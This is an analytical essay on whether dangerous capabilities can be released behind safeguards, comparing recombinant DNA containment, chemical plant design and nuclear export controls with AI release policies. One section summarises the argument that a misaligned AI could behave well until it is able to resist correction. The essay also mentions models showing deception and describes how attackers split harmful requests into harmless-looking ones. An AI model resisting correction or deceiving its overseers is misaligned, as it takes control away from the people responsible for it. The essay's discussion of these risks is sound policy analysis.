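Supporters of release by mitigation have a well-known precedent in biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment because colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer.

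In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary and covered only part of the field. The scientists wanted time to assess the hazards and asked for an international meeting to discuss what should come next.

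About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Their summary statement recommended that most recombinant DNA research continue, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from careful laboratory practice to sealed rooms whose air pressure kept organisms from drifting out. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive in nature and carrier DNA that could not easily spread to other organisms. If a worker spilled a culture, the bacteria were supposed to die before doing harm. The participants still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, including copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, because they thought no available containment was good enough.

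The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, developed a strain for EK2 work that depended on nutrients supplied in the laboratory. NIH also prohibited some experiments and the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

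NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. Researchers have since done an enormous number of experiments. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that nobody had documented harm to public health from the technology.

That record does not prove that containment prevented a disaster. If containment had been holding back a serious and common danger, accidents should have become more frequent when NIH lowered the requirements. They did not, which suggests that scientists had overestimated the hazard of ordinary experiments. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 also concluded that inserted DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects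 mice, into *E. coli*, and found the bacteria far less able to infect mice than the virus was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake.

But the scientists did not know this in 1974, and containment let them find out with less danger. The polyoma researchers worked at the highest level of physical containment because they could not assume the result would be reassuring. Asilomar is therefore good evidence for a cautious rule that changes as people learn about a hazard. It is weaker evidence that safeguards can make a catastrophic capability safe to release, because most of the experiments turned out not to be that dangerous. The weakened bacteria also did not have to withstand people trying to make them dangerous again, whereas safeguards on a public AI model must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

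### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

Some people outside the field objected to the scientists at Asilomar judging the precautions for their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents, who would share the risk, reviewed them. The panel eventually supported the research with some extra precautions, and the work went ahead.

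OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the safeguards, and under the 2025 framework they make the final decision on release. They can also decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse their decisions, and OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model or its safeguards when the company decides this is warranted. The leaders who accept the residual risk are also responsible for the company's revenue, and they bear only a small part of the harm if they are wrong. Even if they judge honestly, they may give themselves the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

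Rivals' releases can also change the standard. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards could then prevent less harm, because the rival's system would already have raised the risk in the world. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Goldman and Kahn (2025) suggested in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, which reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

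Critics still saw a race to the bottom in the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models began to pose them. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents a simple downward spiral, but it still lets them fall to just above the level of the least careful developer. If several companies each decide that a small reduction in their own safeguards adds little risk, they could all end up close to that level.

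Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development without adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It replaced much of the old structure with published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

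Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an "escape clause" for cases in which a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. The reasoning is coherent, because a pause achieves little if someone else soon offers the same capability with fewer safeguards. But a company that originally said it would stop if the residual risk was too high now says it may continue if stopping alone would not help, even though the risk to the public could be as high as the one it had called unacceptable. A company that can proceed without adequate safeguards also has less reason to finish them.

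Some changes to a standard are reasonable. NIH, for example, relaxed its guidelines after experiments and expert reviews suggested that the hazard was smaller than people had feared. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their standards to allow for competitors that may not follow the same rule. A competitor's behaviour may affect how much good a pause would do, but it isn't evidence that the model is less dangerous. In a related objection, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people had written tripwires in 2020, they might well have called for a pause when models showed signs of deception or misalignment, which models have since done. It proposes that companies honour the commitments they would have made then. A developer could answer that it now understands these behaviours better, but it would need to show the evidence, as NIH could.

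The companies have sometimes made their standards stricter too. OpenAI imposed new requirements during Astra's development, and Anthropic delayed its next training run to improve security and alignment, even though its policy no longer promised a pause. These decisions count against the claim that commercial pressure always prevails, but they depended on the companies' willingness to accept the burden.

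Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run. He wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves. OpenAI moved some way towards this position in late 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a defined capability threshold. They wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, but left open who would enforce them. They also proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders could not verify them.

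## The view that a capability which needs safeguards stays too dangerous

Some people think that if a capability could cause a catastrophe without its safeguards, developers should not release it, and perhaps should not build it, however good the safeguards look. There are four separate arguments for this view, and some support much stricter conclusions than others. First, a safeguard makes the harm less frequent but leaves its cause in place. Second, the safeguard has to keep working for as long as the capability exists, and even one failure may be impossible to undo. Third, the promise of safeguards leads people to build and spread things they would otherwise have left alone. Fourth, the need for heavy safeguards is itself a sign that the capability is dangerous.

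### What you don't have can't leak

The best-known statement of the preference for removing hazards is a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", by Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI. The American chemical engineers' institute AIChE (2012) summarises his proposal as eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. At the time, most of the industry thought about safety in terms of added devices, according to tce's *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012).

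Engineers call Kletz's approach inherently safer design. A plant can switch to a less dangerous substance, keep less of a dangerous one, use it in milder conditions, or have a simpler layout with fewer ways to go wrong. AIChE gives the ancient example of building a village on high ground instead of protecting it from floods with dikes. It also cites dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in 1867 by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert material to make it safer to handle.

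The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is the standard example for the approach. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory in India, and the reaction released a highly toxic cloud. *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects* (Hoff, 2023) gives estimates of 4,000 to 20,000 deaths and notes that several safety devices failed to limit the release. The factory made the chemical as a step towards the pesticide and stored it for convenience. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out that if the factory had used the chemical as soon as it was made, it would have had only a few kilograms in its pipes to leak, instead of a hundred tons in storage.

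Bhopal's owners could have kept making their product without storing a large stock of the chemical that leaked. Many dual-use capabilities, such as finding software flaws, don't allow this because the useful skill is also the dangerous one. Kletz's principle gives a developer a good reason to leave weapons knowledge out of a public chatbot that doesn't need it. It gives less guidance about cybersecurity, and his words "where feasible" allow for hazards that nobody can design out, such as the explosive power of dynamite.

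### Safeguards that must work every time

A hazard that remains can cause harm whenever its safeguard fails. If the safeguard fails on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a chance above 99% in 5,000. Adding a second safeguard with the same failure rate would cut the chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts to about 0.1% if the two fail independently, because both would fail together only once in a million attempts.

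The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that safety adds up in this way. He argues in *Normal Accidents* that the parts of some systems interact in unforeseen ways and depend on one another so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. In his view, accidents in such systems are inevitable, and extra warnings and safeguards may create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The Hugging Face break-in resembles these cases in that it began in a test of dangerous capabilities.

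Other researchers studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers and found organisations that had done hazardous work safely for long periods. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists conditions that may explain this, including leaders who put safety first, backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near misses. These researchers therefore think redundancy improves safety, whereas Perrow thinks it makes things worse. Some engineers also object that Perrow paid too little attention to other ways of improving safety, such as following Kletz's advice to simplify a plant, which adds no devices.

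Perrow's argument applies best to safeguards that can disturb the system they protect. A classifier that wrongly routes a harmless question to a weaker model annoys the user but doesn't start a chain of failures. Developers should check what each new safeguard might break, which is a much smaller demand than giving up safeguards.

Anyone who argues that a technology is too dangerous because its safeguards will eventually fail must also show that the harm from one failure would be intolerable. Some car brakes and smoke alarms will fail this year, and people accept them because each failure does limited harm.

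### When one failure would be too many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make that claim about superintelligence, which they define as AI that is smarter and more capable than humans, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic review, spells out a condition that the title omits, that someone builds it "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques".

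Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. A system with the wrong goals might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist correction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their conclusion that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. Developers can test their controls on weaker systems, but a weaker system cannot overpower its developers, so these tests don't show whether the controls would work on a system that could. The first full test would come with a system capable of killing everyone, and if the controls failed, nobody would be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

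Critics dispute both the evidence and the confidence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats central parts of the case as open. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, finds that the book proves less than it claims and barely defends two of the premises it needs, though the writer agrees with about half of what the book says. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no observation could refute the story, but they have a stake in the dispute because their own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Shariatmadari (2025), reviewing the book for the Guardian, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right.

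Direct evidence for a warning about human extinction would come too late to act on, so the lack of it doesn't refute the warning. But researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, such as the claim that training produces goals that developers didn't intend. If Yudkowsky and Soares count bad results as support, they should also lower their estimate of the danger somewhat when the results are good.

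The possibility of irreversible disaster is also not enough to justify stopping a technology, because a rule against any such chance, however small, would forbid almost everything. Someone who wants to stop a technology for this reason must claim that the chance is high or that nobody can show it to be low. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it is very high. So they disagree with developers about the size of the residual risk, and a sufficiently different way of building AI could in principle satisfy them. Their position that superintelligence is too dangerous to build by present methods is stricter than anything in the companies' policies, but it still depends on the method.

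### The 1946 plan and denatured fuel

Safeguards can also change what people decide to build and share. A government that would never export a dangerous technology without safeguards may export it under a promise that its use will be controlled. If the controls then prove weak, the promise will have helped the hazard spread. Nuclear energy has a long record that can be used to test this argument.

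In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, to study how the world might control atomic energy. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

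The consultants started from the fact that peaceful and military programmes need mostly the same materials, plants and skills. If each country ran its own programme and promised not to make bombs, the others would have only its word. The consultants all agreed that inspection could not make such promises safe to rely on. They estimated that guarding one uranium plant of a type then in use would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Suspicion between rivals would give each of them a motive to start secret work.

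Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international authority own and run all the dangerous activities, including uranium mining, enrichment and the reactors that make plutonium. Nobody would have to guess why a country had opened a uranium mine, since opening one would be illegal and would warn everyone else. Countries and companies could run the activities that the group considered safe.

Some of those activities were safe only if the fuel was "denatured". Uranium and plutonium each come in several isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Producers would denature the explosive isotope by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which would spoil the material for bombs but leave it usable in reactors. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them, and a country would need a large, specialised plant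 to do it. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, and some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. The consultants, however, had warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in weapons, and that the line between safe and dangerous would move. They also expected each kilowatt from a safe reactor to require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, where the fuel was made.

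On 9 April the government released a statement by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. Building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant might need only months. Some denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

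Denaturing was especially weak for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the unwanted isotopes than weapons-grade plutonium does. The government declassified this in 1977, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The department concluded in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes could make a weapon, though some were less convenient or efficient. DeVolpi disputes that this matters much in practice, because the exact yield of the 1962 test is still secret and an army is unlikely to choose poor material for its arsenal. Even so, a safeguard that only makes a bomb less attractive to an army is much weaker than the one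 the public imagined in 1946.

The idea worked better for uranium. Fuel in which less than 20% of the uranium is the explosive isotope cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment, which is difficult. Governments later relied on this when they converted research reactors to less enriched fuel.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

The Soviet Union rejected the plan that the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, and no international authority took over the dangerous plants. The United States first tried secrecy. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course with the Atoms for Peace programme, partly because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer other countries nuclear help. A 1954 change in US law let companies export nuclear technology if the receiving country promised not to use it for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects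 of Atoms for Peace* describes the result as a rapid spread of research and power programmes, with controls that American officials did not enforce very strictly. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the United States sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under related programmes.

In 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that without effective international controls even India would "go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium.

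In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. Abraham and Ramana quote the agreement with Canada, which required India to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The American contract had a similar condition. CIRUS was never under international safeguards, which according to Dawn did not exist when Canada sold the reactor, so India's promise of peaceful use was almost the only protection.

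India understood the promise differently from its suppliers. It held that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, such as in engineering, and National Security Archive documents show that it had insisted on being free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in a nuclear device. India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. A State Department official acknowledged in a cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), that the Indians did not accept the American interpretation, and found "no dissimulation" in their earlier public statements.

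The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India cheated and has since admitted that it tested a weapon design. Whether India broke the promise or exploited its vagueness, the suppliers had relied on a distinction with no technical basis, because a country sets off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion the same way it sets off a weapon.

The suppliers had not watched India closely either. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that India's 1974 nuclear test surprised the United States. A later official review found that US intelligence agencies had felt "no sense of urgency" about it. In 1972 they had rated the chances that India had decided to test as "roughly even". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger treated the spread of nuclear weapons as a minor concern, so a warning from the State Department carried little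 weight. The safeguard depended on suppliers being willing to enforce it, and they had other aims, such as good relations with India.

### What inspection has achieved

India's test is strong evidence against peaceful-use promises, but it is little evidence for or against inspection. Kissinger made this point in defending his own government, saying the plutonium came from "a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards". Artistes pour la paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* objects that he left out American encouragement of the technology India used to extract plutonium.

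Inspection has a better record where it was combined with outside pressure. According to the Arms Control Association, the system that grew out of Atoms for Peace detected and defeated attempts to turn civil materials to military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. That system includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safeguards on trade and a widely shared norm against new nuclear-armed states. Fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people predicted in the 1950s and 1960s. The consultants of 1946 were right that inspection is difficult, but they seem to have underestimated what it could do when states also had political reasons not to seek nuclear weapons.

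Nobody can say exactly how much of this the inspectors achieved. Some countries decided they did not need a bomb because they had alliances. The United States sent West Germany 2,710 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 349 kilograms of separated plutonium from mid-1968 to early 1976, and West Germany never built a weapon. Miller (2022) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civil programmes seldom end in weapons, contrary to many officials' fears. India also had help from outside Atoms for Peace. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* shows that India negotiated a reactor agreement with France in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech.

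Given this evidence, the argument that safeguards license the spread of a hazard still holds in a weaker form. Supporters of safeguards agree that they make international nuclear trade possible, and *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* calls them an indispensable condition for it. By the mid-1970s the rules allowed countries to build up plutonium under inspection until they were close to a bomb, without clearly breaking any agreement. Inspectors can report that such a country has kept its agreements, but the country could still change its mind quickly.

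But even if there had been no safeguards, countries might still have exported the technology. India had other possible suppliers, and the Soviet Union wanted customers too. To judge a safeguard fairly, one has to compare what happened when people relied on it with what would have happened if they had refused to. With AI, the comparison would have to include the decision to train a model as well as the decision to release it, because a company that expects to have good safeguards later has a reason to train a dangerous model now. Once the model exists, others can try to steal it, even if the safeguards never arrive.

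### Heavy safeguards as a warning sign

The remaining argument treats safeguards as evidence of danger. Nobody puts a harmless organism in a sealed laboratory. Likewise, when OpenAI pays for extensive monitoring of its models, outsiders can reasonably infer that it thinks something could go badly wrong.

An invented example shows how strongly heavy safeguards suggest that a model is highly hazardous. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are highly hazardous, and developers fit heavy safeguards to 90% of these and to 30% of the rest. Then 42 models have heavy safeguards, and 18 of those are highly hazardous. Someone who knows only that a model has heavy safeguards should raise the probability that it is highly hazardous from 20% to 43%. If developers fitted heavy safeguards to every model as a precaution, the safeguards would not be evidence of hazard. Someone who has seen good tests of a model's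 capabilities would also learn little from its safeguards.

The need for safeguards suggests that a capability has a high inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards are applied. This matters for the residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place, because a given rate of safeguard failure does more damage when the capability is more dangerous. But an observer also needs to know the failure rate to judge the residual risk. Heavy safeguards also do not prove that the inherent risk is high. After Asilomar, scientists took heavy precautions with many recombinant DNA experiments whose dangers proved small.

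Treating safeguards as proof of danger could also discourage people from fitting them. If the public avoided every product with a visible safeguard, companies would have a reason to remove or hide the safeguard, and the hazard would stay the same.

### Technologies that people learned to use safely

A ban on capabilities that would be catastrophic without safeguards would have stopped much of modern industry. Chemical plants hold enough toxic material to poison a town, and airline passengers depend on controls that must work on every flight. Both operate every day because engineers and regulators found ways to keep accidents rare. Opponents of the strict view reply that its supporters count the danger of a technology and ignore what people would lose without it.

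Its supporters answer that people could learn from failures in these industries. Within a year of Bhopal, Chemical Processing reports, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of similar chemicals. Investigators can study a crashed aircraft and tell other airlines what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would not allow a second attempt, so a good record in other industries is little reassurance.

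Industry has learned more slowly, and after more harm, than that answer implies. A British chemical works at Flixborough exploded in 1974, and the accident inspired Kletz's lecture. Chemical Processing argues that the Bhopal disaster ten years later would not have happened if the plant's managers had known and followed the advice that came out of Flixborough. Organisations can also learn from near misses, but only if people report them and someone has the power to act on the reports. How far such learning helps with AI depends on whether smaller failures come before a catastrophic one and resemble it closely enough for people to learn the right lesson.

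Nuclear exporters learned from India's test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the US Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act in 1978. The United States later spent roughly a billion dollars reducing the risks from the highly enriched uranium it had helped to spread, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Nonproliferation Lessons Learned*. These measures could not take back what India had already gained. India openly declared itself a nuclear-armed state in 1998, and CIRUS kept running until 2010.

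## The view that the danger was overstated or the safeguards are in the wrong place

The residual-risk rule and the stricter view both accept the developer's warning that a technology is dangerous. Some critics doubt the warning, arguing that if a company can sell a product safely two months after calling it dangerous, the product was never too dangerous to release. Other critics make an independent argument. They expect people to misuse AI but think developers put the safeguards in the wrong place, because most of the useful protection is outside the model.

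### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to a company that announces, "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head", and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million to customers it chooses. Altman said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

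Altman also conceded that "there are going to be legitimate safety concerns". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he expected some very dangerous models to need a different kind of release, though OpenAI would lean towards wider access. His complaint was mainly about who gets control, so it doesn't rule out restricting a model. In September OpenAI itself limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The bomb-shelter comparison is also unfair about the money, since the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit the company offered to users of the model.

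Other critics questioned the capability itself. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, said many smaller models were just as capable. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, objected that the test was easier than a real attack because sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer, was turned off. He also thought open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did.

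The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that language models had been finding software flaws for years. Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and he called this solid incremental progress. But the share of failed tasks fell by about half. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of success equal to the benchmark score, the chance of completing it would rise from 13% to 40%. A modest gain on single tasks can therefore make long attacks much more likely to succeed, although real attacks don't follow such a simple model.

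Independent testing supports part of each side's case. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. However, the institute's test systems lacked many protections that real ones have. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared Mythos's success to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He called Mythos "a big deal" but doubted the most apocalyptic predictions.

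### Whether the June release refuted the April warning

Marcus was sceptical when Anthropic released Fable in June. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warning and that, now that companies were starting to limit their spending on AI, Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release". He said Anthropic had simply "tacked some guardrails on".

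Anthropic sold the model to the public only with safeguards. The release therefore doesn't refute the claim that the model was too dangerous to sell without them, though it would refute a claim that the model was too dangerous to sell in any form.

Anthropic had made only the weaker claim in April. Many headlines shortened it to "too dangerous to release", and Marcus's argument is stronger against those headlines than against the announcement.

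He still has reason to be suspicious of the speed. Anthropic might have improved its safeguards as quickly as it said, lowered its standard because it wanted the revenue, or exaggerated in April how much protection the model needed. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because Anthropic set no measurable standard in April. If it had published the results its safeguards had to achieve, anyone could have compared them with the June tests.

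### What a commercial motive can show

Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a frightening description of a product also advertises its power. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security managers and vendors also have reason to stress severe consequences, even when they privately expect much less harm. Swire called the Mythos announcement a public relations success, but he also thought every defender should take the model seriously.

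An opinion piece in Mint treats the restricted release as a sign that Anthropic is sincere, because the company gave up revenue by withholding the model. The lost revenue is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company might willingly lose some sales if its caution impressed investors, and the same article mentions talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. The article concludes that Anthropic's chief executive probably believes his warnings, that the threat is probably real, and that the company benefits anyway.

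In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge that AI company leaders invented their fears to sell products. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no product to sell, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This evidence makes the charge unlikely to be true, but it is of little use in judging whether Mythos was as good at hacking as Anthropic claimed, because the survey was about a different danger and predates the model.

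People should consider a company's motives when deciding how far to trust its word, but outsiders can test for themselves whether the model can break into a computer. The same applies to Altman's criticism, because he runs a rival company and would benefit if customers stopped believing Anthropic.

### GPT-2 and the absence of disaster

OpenAI had made a similar decision in 2019, when it temporarily withheld GPT-2, a model that generates text. According to Scientific American, no major developer judged another system too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld Mythos. Alberto Romero (2026) writes in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that OpenAI appealed to the presumed dangers of a system whose full capability nobody yet knew. Anthropic withheld Mythos after using it to find thousands of flaws. Even if OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2, Anthropic could still have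 been right about Mythos, because it had measured what the model could do.

A lack of known disasters after a release is weak evidence that the original worry was foolish. This applies even to GPT-2, though the decision to withhold it at first is easy to mock now that anyone can use much stronger models. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous model has a 20% chance each year of causing a serious incident that people trace to it, while a harmless one has none. After one quiet year, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 44%. After five, it is still about 25%.

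The evidence is weaker still if people fail to trace incidents. Text from a language model looks much like text from a person, so investigators may never learn that a fraudster used a model. If they trace only half of the serious incidents in the example, one quiet year lowers the probability to 47%.

A quiet period also does not show that withholding the model prevented harm. Researchers would need to compare it with what would have happened under an immediate release. Marcus's observation in June that the world had not ended has the same problem. Only selected organisations had been able to use Mythos until then, so those two months showed very little about what an unguarded public release would have done.

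### Safety depends on the setting

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that developers were looking for safety in the wrong place. With few exceptions, they wrote, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

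Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal information or gain access to a computer. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Its text can be identical to that of a genuine work email, because the harmful part is the webpage behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. An email scanner, however, can check the link.

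They find the same difficulty with biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, is ordinary biology. With disinformation, an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. The attacker doesn't need to bypass the safeguards in either case, because the model is supposed to answer each request. Better protection against bypasses therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

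Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think it is useful to monitor how people use a closed model, since an analyst who can look at hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a filter that checks a single request. But they want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses. A developer that builds the best attack it can with its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

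*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that many protections belong elsewhere but rejects a general rule against putting them in the model. Fable illustrates why, because its handling of biology and chemistry is close to the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be necessary, yet most users could still work normally. Refusing all requests about virology is much more practical than refusing all requests about email.

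Fable's classifiers could not reliably tell whether a request came from a defender or an attacker, which also supports part of their argument. Trusted access provides some of the missing context, but a vetted user can still be malicious.

### Measuring marginal risk

If safety depends on the setting, showing that a model's release is dangerous requires comparing the model with what attackers already have, as well as listing the harmful things it can do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for this comparison. The method was designed for open-weight models, but its questions apply to other releases too.

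An assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The assessor next describes the risk that exists without the model, then the existing defences against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of marginal risk, assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to two cases.

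| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one usable flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualised images |
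| Existing defences | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches and rewards for reporting flaws | Online platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| Marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can tune open models to depict a particular person; real cases have caused harm |
| Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, since the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
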